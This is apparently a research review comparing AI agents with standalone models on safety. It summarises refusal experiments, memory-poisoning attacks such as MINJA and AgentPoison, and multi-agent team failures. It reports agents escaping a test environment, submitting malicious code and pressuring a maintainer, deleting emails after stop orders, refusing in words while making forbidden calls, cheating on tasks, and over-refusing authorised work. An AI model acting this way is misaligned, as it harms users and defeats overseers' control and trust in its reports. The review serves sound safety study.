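| Indirect prompt injection | Divided between exploiting a trust mismatch (amplified) and attacks on external resources (new) | Existing | Mostly agent-native |
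| Wrong tool calls | Function-calling hallucination: new | No separate entry; closest to hallucinations and misinterpretation: existing | Outside its scope |
| Biased actions | Discriminatory actions: amplified; bias added to a database: new | Bias amplification: existing; harms of allocation: novel | Outside its scope |

The clearest disagreement is over memory poisoning, though neither group is mistaken, because they compare agents with different systems. Bryan and colleagues classify it as existing because a few earlier AI systems already had memories. Shahriar and colleagues classify it as agent-native because they compare the agent with a model on its own, which has no memory to poison.

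Microsoft and the survey use different tests as well as different baselines. Microsoft's test is whether anyone has observed the failure outside agents, while the survey's is whether the attack could exist without the scaffold. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations has one component of a scaffold but may never act on its own. Poisoning its memory would still count as an agent-native attack under the survey's rule, so "native to the scaffold" would describe this class more accurately.

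The same difference in baselines explains the labels for indirect prompt injection, but the disagreement over wrong tool calls is about the boundary between entries. In Microsoft's example of hallucination, a laboratory agent invents a melting point and overheats the equipment. IBM's *Function calling hallucination risk for AI* (2025) covers calls with wrong parameters, such as an excessive temperature sent to a furnace, and classifies them as specific to agentic AI. The same accident could therefore count as an existing risk on Microsoft's list and a new one on IBM's. Even IBM's label depends on a baseline that excludes chatbots with plug-ins, which were already calling tools in 2023.

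Taxonomies can class the same biased action as novel, amplified or traditional. Suppose the refund agent has a fixed daily budget and tends to pay customers with fluent English first. Microsoft would call this a harm of allocation, which it classes as novel. IBM would call it a discriminatory action, which it classes as amplified. But in 2024 IBM had listed decision bias as a traditional risk, and biased software could already refuse people loans in 2015.

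The survey has the same problem with reward gaming, or reward hacking. Shahriar and colleagues include it among their five agent-native mechanisms, yet the boat-racing system that Chan and colleagues described gamed its reward without a language model. Reward gaming has a long history in AI and is new only in comparison with models that just answer questions.

### The case that agents only enlarge old risks

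Two opinion articles published two days apart on the technology site TechRadar in October 2026 disagreed over whether agents create new risks. In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. In *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security*, Cooke (2026) argues that autonomy brings new risks that organisations must learn to govern.

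Cosgrove's side is strongest on harms and access. An agent can lose a shop's money or leak a customer's address, but so can a clerk, and so could earlier software. The difference is that the model can now reach more. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change data can be more dangerous than a stronger model with tight limits.

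In Lorica's main example, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testers had switched off the safety filters, and the network was less isolated than they assumed. Lorica attributes the incident to these architecture and configuration decisions and thinks calling the models "rogue" explains little.

Microsoft's own results give this side some support, since three of the five failures in its summary came from the existing list. Some of its remedies are also old. For example, to stop an agent from claiming authority it does not have, the company recommends verifying the agent's identity, as engineers already do for people and programs. A security team that treated agents as wholly new might neglect such basic measures while it waited for special tools.

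### The case that some risks differ in kind

The same incident also supports the other side. Weak isolation explains how the OpenAI models got out, but an ordinary program with the same access would not have looked for a way out. The models reportedly found and used a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Inherited access usually does damage only when a thief or a careless employee uses it. An agent can do the damage itself while pursuing a legitimate task, like the agent that dismissed an employee when a manager wanted advice.

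Some failures also occur only with agents. For example, one agent cannot impersonate another when there is a single program that responds only to its user. Some of these failures defeat protections that work elsewhere. A scanner that looks for harmful code may miss a harmful instruction written in plain English in an add-on's description. A filter that examines each message separately can miss a session in which individually acceptable messages lead to an unacceptable outcome.

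Much of this dispute depends on whether people count harms or causes. Cosgrove's side is largely right about harms, since every example here ends in a kind of loss that organisations had already met. But some of the causes are new, so the claim that agents only inherit risk is too strong. For an organisation, the most useful question is whether its existing protections still work. A cap on total daily refunds would limit the loss from a poisoned memory, a mistyped amount or a dishonest clerk. But a check on the wording of each email would not catch an agent that had gradually accepted a false refund policy over 40 messages.

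### Reusing an old assessment

Suppose the shop assessed its drafting assistant in 2024 and now wants to reuse that assessment for the refund agent. If a risk is unchanged, as with copyright in the training data, the old finding still stands. If a risk is amplified, the shop can keep the description but needs new estimates of likelihood and severity, and must check that each safeguard still exists. If a risk is new, the shop has to assess it from scratch.

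The most serious mistake would be to assume that the risks Microsoft calls "existing" have already been dealt with. Suppose hidden instructions change the assistant's draft in two of every 10,000 emails, and staff catch nine in ten of the bad drafts. The old assessment would correctly give a rate of 0.2 harmful replies per 10,000 emails. The refund agent uses the same model, but nobody reads its work, so the rate rises to two. This existing risk is now ten times as high, and each failure may include a payment.

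If the drafting assistant remembers earlier customers, an attacker can already poison its memory. A reader who took the survey's "agent-native" label literally would miss this risk by looking for memory poisoning only in the refund agent.

The agent lists leave out some risks that still need attention, so the shop should keep its 2024 list and read the agent list beside it. It also can't rely on old tests of the model. Microsoft warns that testing a model by itself will not reveal approval bypasses that need no click, false claims of authority between agents, or contaminated sessions. Finding those requires testing the whole system over complete tasks.

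Whatever a failure's label, Microsoft advises developers using version 2.0 to ask whether it could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. The shop could answer all three questions for duplicate refunds by sending the agent the same claim twice in a test copy of its payment system.

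## Tests of whether a model's safe behaviour survives inside an agent, 2024 to 2026

The shop can find out whether its agent pays duplicates by sending a test claim twice. Finding out whether the agent behaves worse than the model inside it takes a paired experiment, in which researchers give one model the same requests on its own and inside a scaffold. Most paired experiments measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email, once it can act. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but they do most of that training and testing on conversations.

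### The first paired experiments

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 harmful tasks for a web browser, matched each one to a chat version, and tried both versions on eight models from 2024. For example, one chat version asked for a draft of an email coaxing someone into revealing their social security number, and the browser version asked the agent to write that email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

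The other models varied widely. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the tasks, and the one built on Claude 3 Opus attempted 11%. Llama 3.1 seems to have become safer in the browser, with its rate falling from 23% to 10%. The researchers had checked that each agent could complete ten harmless tasks, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain the low figures.

The two versions of each task differed slightly because the browser version included the details an agent needed to finish without help. An AI model judged the results, and manual checks found that it made mistakes in both directions. Kumar and colleagues thought the mistakes were too few to change the main finding, which is plausible for a gap as large as GPT-4o's.

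Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find out which part of the scaffold was responsible. They used the same version of GPT-4o and the same agent software, OpenHands, throughout, and added components one at a time. They made ten harmful requests three times each, so every percentage below comes from 30 runs.

| Configuration | Clear refusals | Runs |
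|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| With the user's goal also in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 93.3% | 28 of 30 |
| With actions chosen one step at a time as well | 73.3% | 22 of 30 |
| With a running record of web pages and past actions as well (the full agent) | 53.3% | 16 of 30 |

The full agent completed the harmful task in ten of the 30 runs. The first drop, of only two runs, could easily be due to chance. The overall loss of 14 refusals is much harder to explain by chance, although three attempts at the same request are not independent evidence.

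The order in which the researchers added the components also matters. When they left the goal as it was in the user's message, choosing actions step by step made no difference. The 20-point drop in the third row therefore comes from two design choices combined and cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Chiang and colleagues used mock websites from the earlier experiment. Their agent completed a third of its tasks, while Kumar and colleagues' GPT-4o agent attempted three quarters. The two teams used different requests, and Chiang's team counted completed harm while Kumar's counted attempts, so neither percentage is a fixed property of GPT-4o.

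In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for malicious programs, with and without the OpenHands coding agent. Harmful output was on average 1.6 times as common with the agent. It rose from 11% to 26% for Qwen3-235B and from 35% to 72.5% for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 34% to 15% for GPT-4.1.

That fall is partly a result of the test's design. GPT-4.1's responses still offered help in about 35% of cases, but they often included a clarifying question, which nobody answered because the test was fully automated. If a person had been there to answer, the improvement might have disappeared.

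Shahriar and colleagues cite all three experiments as evidence that safety training does not reliably transfer to agents.

### Results on newer models

The models in those experiments are now old. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, October 2026) reports a paired test of 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each request combined text with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models answered both directly and with the option of using four tools, which could label objects, zoom in, read text and run code on the image.

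All 11 models refused harmful requests less often with tools. The share they failed to refuse rose by between 2.3 percentage points (GPT-5.4) and 12.6 points (GLM-5V-Turbo). For Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

These increases are far smaller than GPT-4o's 62 points in 2024, but they are not proof that newer models carry their training over better, because the agents differed as well as the models. The tools in this test could only examine a picture, not send an email or move money, and the output was still a written answer. The older experiments used scaffolds that could do much more.

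*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing real actions. It gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in chat and then with tools, including one for wire transfers. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call once it had tools. These failures occurred even though the scaffold was minimal, with no memory or planning.

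A model's words and actions can also differ within a single run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored the final message separately from the tool calls. Every model had runs in which its message refused the request although it had made the forbidden call. One model cited data protection rules to the user while calling tools to query and export clinical data. There were still 219 such runs across the six models when the standing instructions required the model to check that each action was authorised. If the refund agent behaved like this, a manager who read only its emails would see a refusal and not know that the agent had made the payment.

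During a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model about the action in a separate chat-style question, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, which made it look much safer than its behaviour in the replays did.

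The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incident does not show how often customers would encounter this behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also referred more often to being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because models might behave more carefully in situations that look like tests.

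In December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, reported how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cannot show that running a model as an agent makes it cheat more, because nobody ran the same tasks in chat, where many of them would make no sense.

The evidence suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In Takehi and colleagues' test, it affected refusals far more than adding tools did. Without tools, the failure rate was 13.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.3% for AdaReasoner, a small model tuned for tool use. Adding tools changed no model's rate by more than 12.6 points.

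### Bias, harmful content and hallucination

Refusals get most of the attention but cover only part of any risk taxonomy. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also measured bias and harmful content. They tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered alone and then as an agent that could decide to search Wikipedia or the web. An AI evaluator scored the answers from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to less stereotyped or less harmful answers.

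Every model became more biased with retrieval. On one of the two bias tests, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 4.83 to 2.22 when it could search Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 4.28 to 3.54. The change in harmful content was less consistent. GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 on one harmfulness test, while Qwen2.5 3B's fell from 4.82 to 3.78 on the other.

Retrieval also made the answers more accurate. Llama 3.2's average score on factual questions about Wikipedia material rose from 2.15 to 2.95. Adding retrieval thus worsened one risk in a taxonomy and reduced another. Llama 3.2's harmfulness score did not change significantly on 250 harmless requests, so the damage seems to depend on what users ask.

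Whether the decline should be attributed to agents depends on what they are compared with. Many chatbots now search the web, and Yu and colleagues found that most of the decline came with the first retrieved document. If a shop's drafting assistant already retrieves documents, it probably already has this increase in bias, and giving it a payment tool would not add the increase again.

Hallucination is harder to compare, because in an agent it can take the form of a wrong tool call. Li and colleagues report that in ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark with simulated tools, even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures flagged by the benchmark to be real-world risks. Li and colleagues describe the most common failure of this type as wrong details in tool calls, caused by hallucination or misunderstanding.

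ToolEmu has no chat version of its tasks, so its results don't show whether a model makes more mistakes when it has tools. Researchers could test this by asking a model to write out the details of a bank transfer in plain text, then asking it to make the same transfer with a tool, and counting the wrong account numbers in each case. If the counts matched, tool access would have made the errors more harmful but not more frequent.

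In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's autonomy and access magnify the impact of existing problems such as hallucination and jailbreaks. Unlike most authors, they also name a risk that agents do not make fundamentally worse. This is model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to recover information about its training data. They leave it out of their survey because agents still use the model only through its ordinary inputs and outputs. This reasoning is sensible, but it is based on how agents are designed and should be checked with a paired experiment.

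### Why refusals get lost

Part of the explanation is that many agents copy the user's goal into the system prompt, where developers normally put rules for the model. Safety training best covers harmful requests that arrive as user messages, as they do in a chat, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that models have seen few harmful requests in the system prompt during training. Some agents also have a model rewrite the goal first, which can soften it or add details that the user never gave. When the researchers removed the rewriting, clear refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points.

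Working in small steps may hide the purpose of a task. To send a fraudulent email, an agent finds the address box, types an address, fills in the text and clicks a button. Each step looks ordinary, but the fraud would be easier to notice in a complete plan written in advance. The evidence for this is thin. With the goal in the system prompt, GPT-4o clearly refused in 25 of 30 runs when it planned everything at once and in 22 when it chose one step at a time.

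The agent loop can also lead a model to reverse a refusal. In a conversation, the model normally does nothing more after refusing unless the user tries again. Saha and colleagues found in their logs that OpenHands responded to a refusal with an automatic message to continue, and the model often reversed its decision in later steps. Kumar and colleagues saw agents apologise and decline several times before carrying on with the task. Developers can fix this by making the scaffold stop when the model refuses. Better training alone might not fix it if the loop still continues after a refusal.

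Long contexts are a popular explanation for the drop in safety, but the evidence is mixed. When Kumar and colleagues placed a web page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in front of the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 became less safe. Giving the models tools in an ordinary chat did not reproduce the drop. The researchers suspect that the combination of long contexts and tools matters, and that developers had included too few agent tasks in safety training. Longer contexts may have a different effect, as Li and colleagues cite later work in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% beyond 100,000 tokens.

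Takehi and colleagues call their version of this idea context dilution, meaning that tool results pile up and bury the harmful request. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the model made more tool calls. But cause and effect could run the other way, because a model that recognises the harm immediately can refuse without calling a tool, while one that is going to answer will keep using tools to examine the picture.

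Their next test is more convincing because it changed what the model was shown. They repeated the original request and image just before the model's final answer, and failures to refuse fell by 7.6% on average. In another test, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate was almost the same, at 34.0% with one version and 34.2% with the other.

Using a tool therefore seems to matter more than what the tool returns. Yu and colleagues found something similar with documents. A single document was enough to lower refusals, and retrieving more of them, or finding relevant ones about three times as often, changed little. Both teams also suggest that using a tool shifts the model's focus from judging the request to reporting what it found. This fits the results better than the amount of text does, since ten documents should then have lowered refusals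 much more than one. Even when Takehi and colleagues' models refused, 52% of their answers after tool use opened with a description of the image, whereas without tools 81% opened with a refusal or a safety concern.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the change inside the models by measuring the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had found to be stronger when a model is about to refuse. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with more unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped using tools. It seldom chose a safer call instead. The weakened signal is part of the explanation, but a developer who simply strengthened it would also get an agent that did less work.

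Plain safety instructions can help substantially, but the effect varies by model. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt, the share of refused requests that later led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Saha and colleagues told coding agents to check the request and the existing files for danger before starting. Four of the five models tested became roughly 19 to 43 percentage points less likely to help, while Qwen3-235B hardly changed.

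### What "amplified" means as a quantity

The ways researchers measure likelihood can lead to different conclusions about how much an agent amplifies a risk, or even whether it does. Saha and colleagues' 1.6-fold increase is the average of seven ratios, one for each model. Averaging the rates first gives 31.4% without the agent and 44.8% with it, a 1.4-fold increase. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Qwen3-235B had the largest ratio, 2.3, but gained only 15 percentage points, while Llama 3 8B gained 37.5 points with a ratio of 2.1. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the model alone never complied, so a ratio cannot be calculated.

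Percentage points are usually more useful to an organisation than relative increases, because it can use them to estimate the number of extra incidents. A tenfold rise from one case in a million may matter less than a rise from 20% to 30%.

Gupta and colleagues' data raise a more serious difficulty. Their main measure counts how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to unsafe calls when the model had tools. The next table compares that measure with the overall rates.

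| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to unsafe tool calls | Share of chat refusals that became unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

All five models became less safe according to the last column, but only Qwen and Llama did according to the first two. The other three made unsafe calls less often than they had failed to refuse in chat.

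The first column overstates harm in chat, because a model can fail to refuse and still write something harmless. The last column has the opposite bias. It leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat but handled safely with tools, so it can never show an improvement. It would probably be above zero even if researchers compared two chat runs, since models do not always answer the same request in the same way.

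Command R's low rate is also less reassuring than it looks. The model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Using tools less often limits the harm an agent can do, but it also makes the agent less useful.

Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in their tool requests but not in their chat requests, so the wording changed along with the scaffold. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem in an experiment on transferring funds, which keeps the prompts and policies identical and changes only whether the model can use its tools. The outcomes still differ in kind, because the chat version cannot move any money and researchers can judge only what it writes.

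An agent can also become more likely to attempt harm while causing less of it. When Chiang and colleagues moved their agent from mock-up websites to real ones, clear refusals fell from 16 runs to three, but completed harmful tasks fell from ten to one because the real pages were too complicated for the agent to operate. A more capable agent would lose that accidental protection. Coding agents also attempt more harm than they complete. In Saha and colleagues' main test with an empty workspace, an average of 58% of requests produced harmful code, but only 27% produced harmful code that ran to the end.

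Refusing can also be the wrong outcome. *AgentBoundary* (2026) altered the same tasks so that some looked risky but were authorised, while others looked routine but were not. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A test that counted only blocked actions would rate this model as nearly perfect. If a refund agent turned down most valid claims for expensive goods, it would harm customers, and risk taxonomies count such unfair refusals as a harm too.

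### Do different tests agree?

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no statistically significant agreement in how the models ranked. If agents had a general level of safety, the rankings should have been similar. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, indirect prompt injection and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they cancel out completely, was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

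A W of 0.10 is lower than the average of 0.25 for four random rankings, which will partly match by luck. It implies an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on another. The p-value means that random rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time.

With only four benchmarks and twelve models, the comparison could have missed a modest amount of real agreement. The benchmarks also measured different things, so their rankings can differ even if each test works. For example, a model may reliably refuse to help criminals and still obey instructions hidden in a web page. But the result does rule out using one benchmark's ranking as a guide to agent safety in general.

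The word "amplified" needs the same caution. The paired experiments support it for refusals in most of the models tested, and for bias when small models gain access to search. But the size of the effect depends on the model, the scaffold, the requests and the counting method, and for a few models so does its direction. Anyone applying a claim of amplified risk to another system needs to know all four.

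To compare its two systems on old claims, the shop would need about 1,100 separate claims for each system. By the usual statistical standards, that would give it an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in wrong payments from 2% of claims to 4%. A trial with 30 claims per system, the number of runs behind each of Chiang and colleagues' percentages, would usually miss that increase.

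## Risks that appear when agents keep memory or work in teams, 2025 to 2026

The paired experiments mostly tested one agent at a time on a fresh task, so they could not reveal problems that carry over from earlier tasks or arise between agents. These problems are the strongest candidates for new taxonomy entries, because a model used alone keeps no information between requests and does not interact with other agents.

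### False notes in memory

An agent with long-term memory writes notes during one task and looks them up during another, so a false note can harm a different user weeks later. If the refund agent wrongly records that the shop accepts returns of opened software, it may find that note whenever a customer requests a refund for software. A false note planted deliberately would spread in the same way. Taxonomists disagree about whether this kind of memory poisoning is an existing risk or an agent-native one.

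An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without direct access to it. Shahriar and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to make an agent store harmful reasoning, which the agent later retrieves while serving another user. The harmful record entered memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded in 76.8%. Another attack, AgentPoison, altered fewer than 0.1% of the entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base and achieved its full aim in 62.6% of cases. The agent's normal performance fell by less than 1%, so an operator who monitored only that would probably miss the attack.

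These rates show that the attacks are feasible but don't measure how common they are. The attacks would also be hard to trace, because the log for the day of a wrong payment might contain no sign of the attacker, who wrote to the shop a month earlier.

### Instructions that disappear from a summary

When a long task nears the agent's context limit, most scaffolds have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the full record and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress, but it can omit a restriction even without an attacker.

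In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent started deleting emails when she used it on her real inbox. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction.

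Yue's own diagnosis, that the agent had lost an earlier instruction, explains only part of what happened. The messages on Willison's blog show that she told the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while it carried on. Those orders were new, so the lost instruction does not explain why the agent ignored them.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study prompted by the incident, tested an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a similar task. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30. The instruction remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the instruction was missing.

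Losing the instruction may not be the whole cause here either. When the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. A message telling the agent to continue also appeared only after compaction, and the agent might have taken it as permission.

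*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening an agent's record more cleanly from the effect of losing a limit stated in it. Agents crossed an explicit limit in 87% of runs when a summary omitted it, but in 0% when they had the full record or a summary that kept the limit. The overall risk therefore also depends on how often summaries omit limits.

Compaction often seems to lose instructions. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the summarising models were small, and some histories combined many unrelated conversations, which probably made the task harder. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting.

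Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. An average of about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, but compacting earlier and more often barely changed those two models' task scores. An agent can recover lost progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

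A developer who measures only finished work could therefore miss the problem. A small trial can also fail to reveal it, as Yue's did, because a test inbox may never fill the context window.

One remedy is to store restrictions separately and add them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of instructions this way. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method, and distinguishes deleted instructions from those that remain in a long context but receive too little attention. Adding a rule back fixes the deletion but may not make the agent pay enough attention to it. A cap on refunds in the shop's payment system would apply regardless of what the agent's summary contained.

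Chat services and agent scaffolds can both compact a long conversation, and Wang and colleagues found some of their lowest retention rates in ordinary chat. The risk is new compared with a model that answers a single request. Long-running chatbots already have it, but agents amplify it because a forgotten instruction can lead to deleted emails instead of an unwanted answer.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

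The most detailed classification of team risks is by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, one of the reports behind the subdomain that the MIT team added to its repository. It describes three failure modes, which depend on what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together
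- conflict, when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none
- collusion, when agents cooperate although they should be competing, for example by keeping prices high

In the report's example of miscoordination, one model learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while the same models without this training failed in two. Each rule works if everyone follows it, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem.

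The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The invented examples below return to the shop, which now has a second agent that checks for fraud and some customers who send their own agents.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | The fraud checker never sees the courier's damage report |
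| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | One false fraud warning spreads to every agent that reads the file |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favour bad behaviour | The shop keeps whichever agent refuses the most claims |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Customers' agents inflate claims, the shop's agent offers less, and both go further |
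| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | One agent won't return the goods before payment, and the other won't pay first |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | One agent can create orders and another can refund them, so together they can pay out money without a sale |
| Multi-agent security | Groups offer attackers new ways in | A hidden instruction passes from one agent to the next |

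Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Their list includes risks that are new in groups of agents and risks that are only harder to manage there. Several of their real cases, such as the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices, predate language models. In early 2025 they wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged.

### When nobody owns the result

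In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to one agent and to a team with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated this with five Claude models and did not find the decline in miscoordination that Hammond and colleagues expected as agents became more capable.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, a missed case was fatal, and the software had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The software could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient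 on average.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, or about 16 of the 28 patients. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted the gap on either task from tests of the model alone or from the other task.

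The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data. When they noticed missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or pass it on. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so those behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

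That figure is probably less exact than it looks. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but it also knew each run's final score, which may have biased its labels. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The tests of the remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the effect.

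| Change to the sepsis team | Estimated gain in cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and responsible agent | 31.8 points | 62% |

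The specification seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the job, while having a safety lead meant that someone checked the whole. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though with Opus 4.6 the recommender team still trailed the single agent by 8 points. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

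The goals were incompatible, so a lower safety score also meant a lower cost. The gap therefore reflects a different choice as well as carelessness. Developers also often want an agent to stay within its assigned task. A programmer agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would create other risks.

### One agent per person

In that experiment, all the agents worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent serving everyone, across 77 scenarios. The results below are for two models when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

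| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

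In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. In the job budget task, many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. For group orders, the problem was partly timing. The agent placing the order was sent the special request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in view at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%.

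The same remedy did not work in every setting. Adding a lead agent improved results with the job budget, but it barely helped with group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and let only a lead place the order, Opus 5 teams met the request 47.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 45.5% they reached by just trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95.3%, above the single agent's original score, so separate agents need not do worse.

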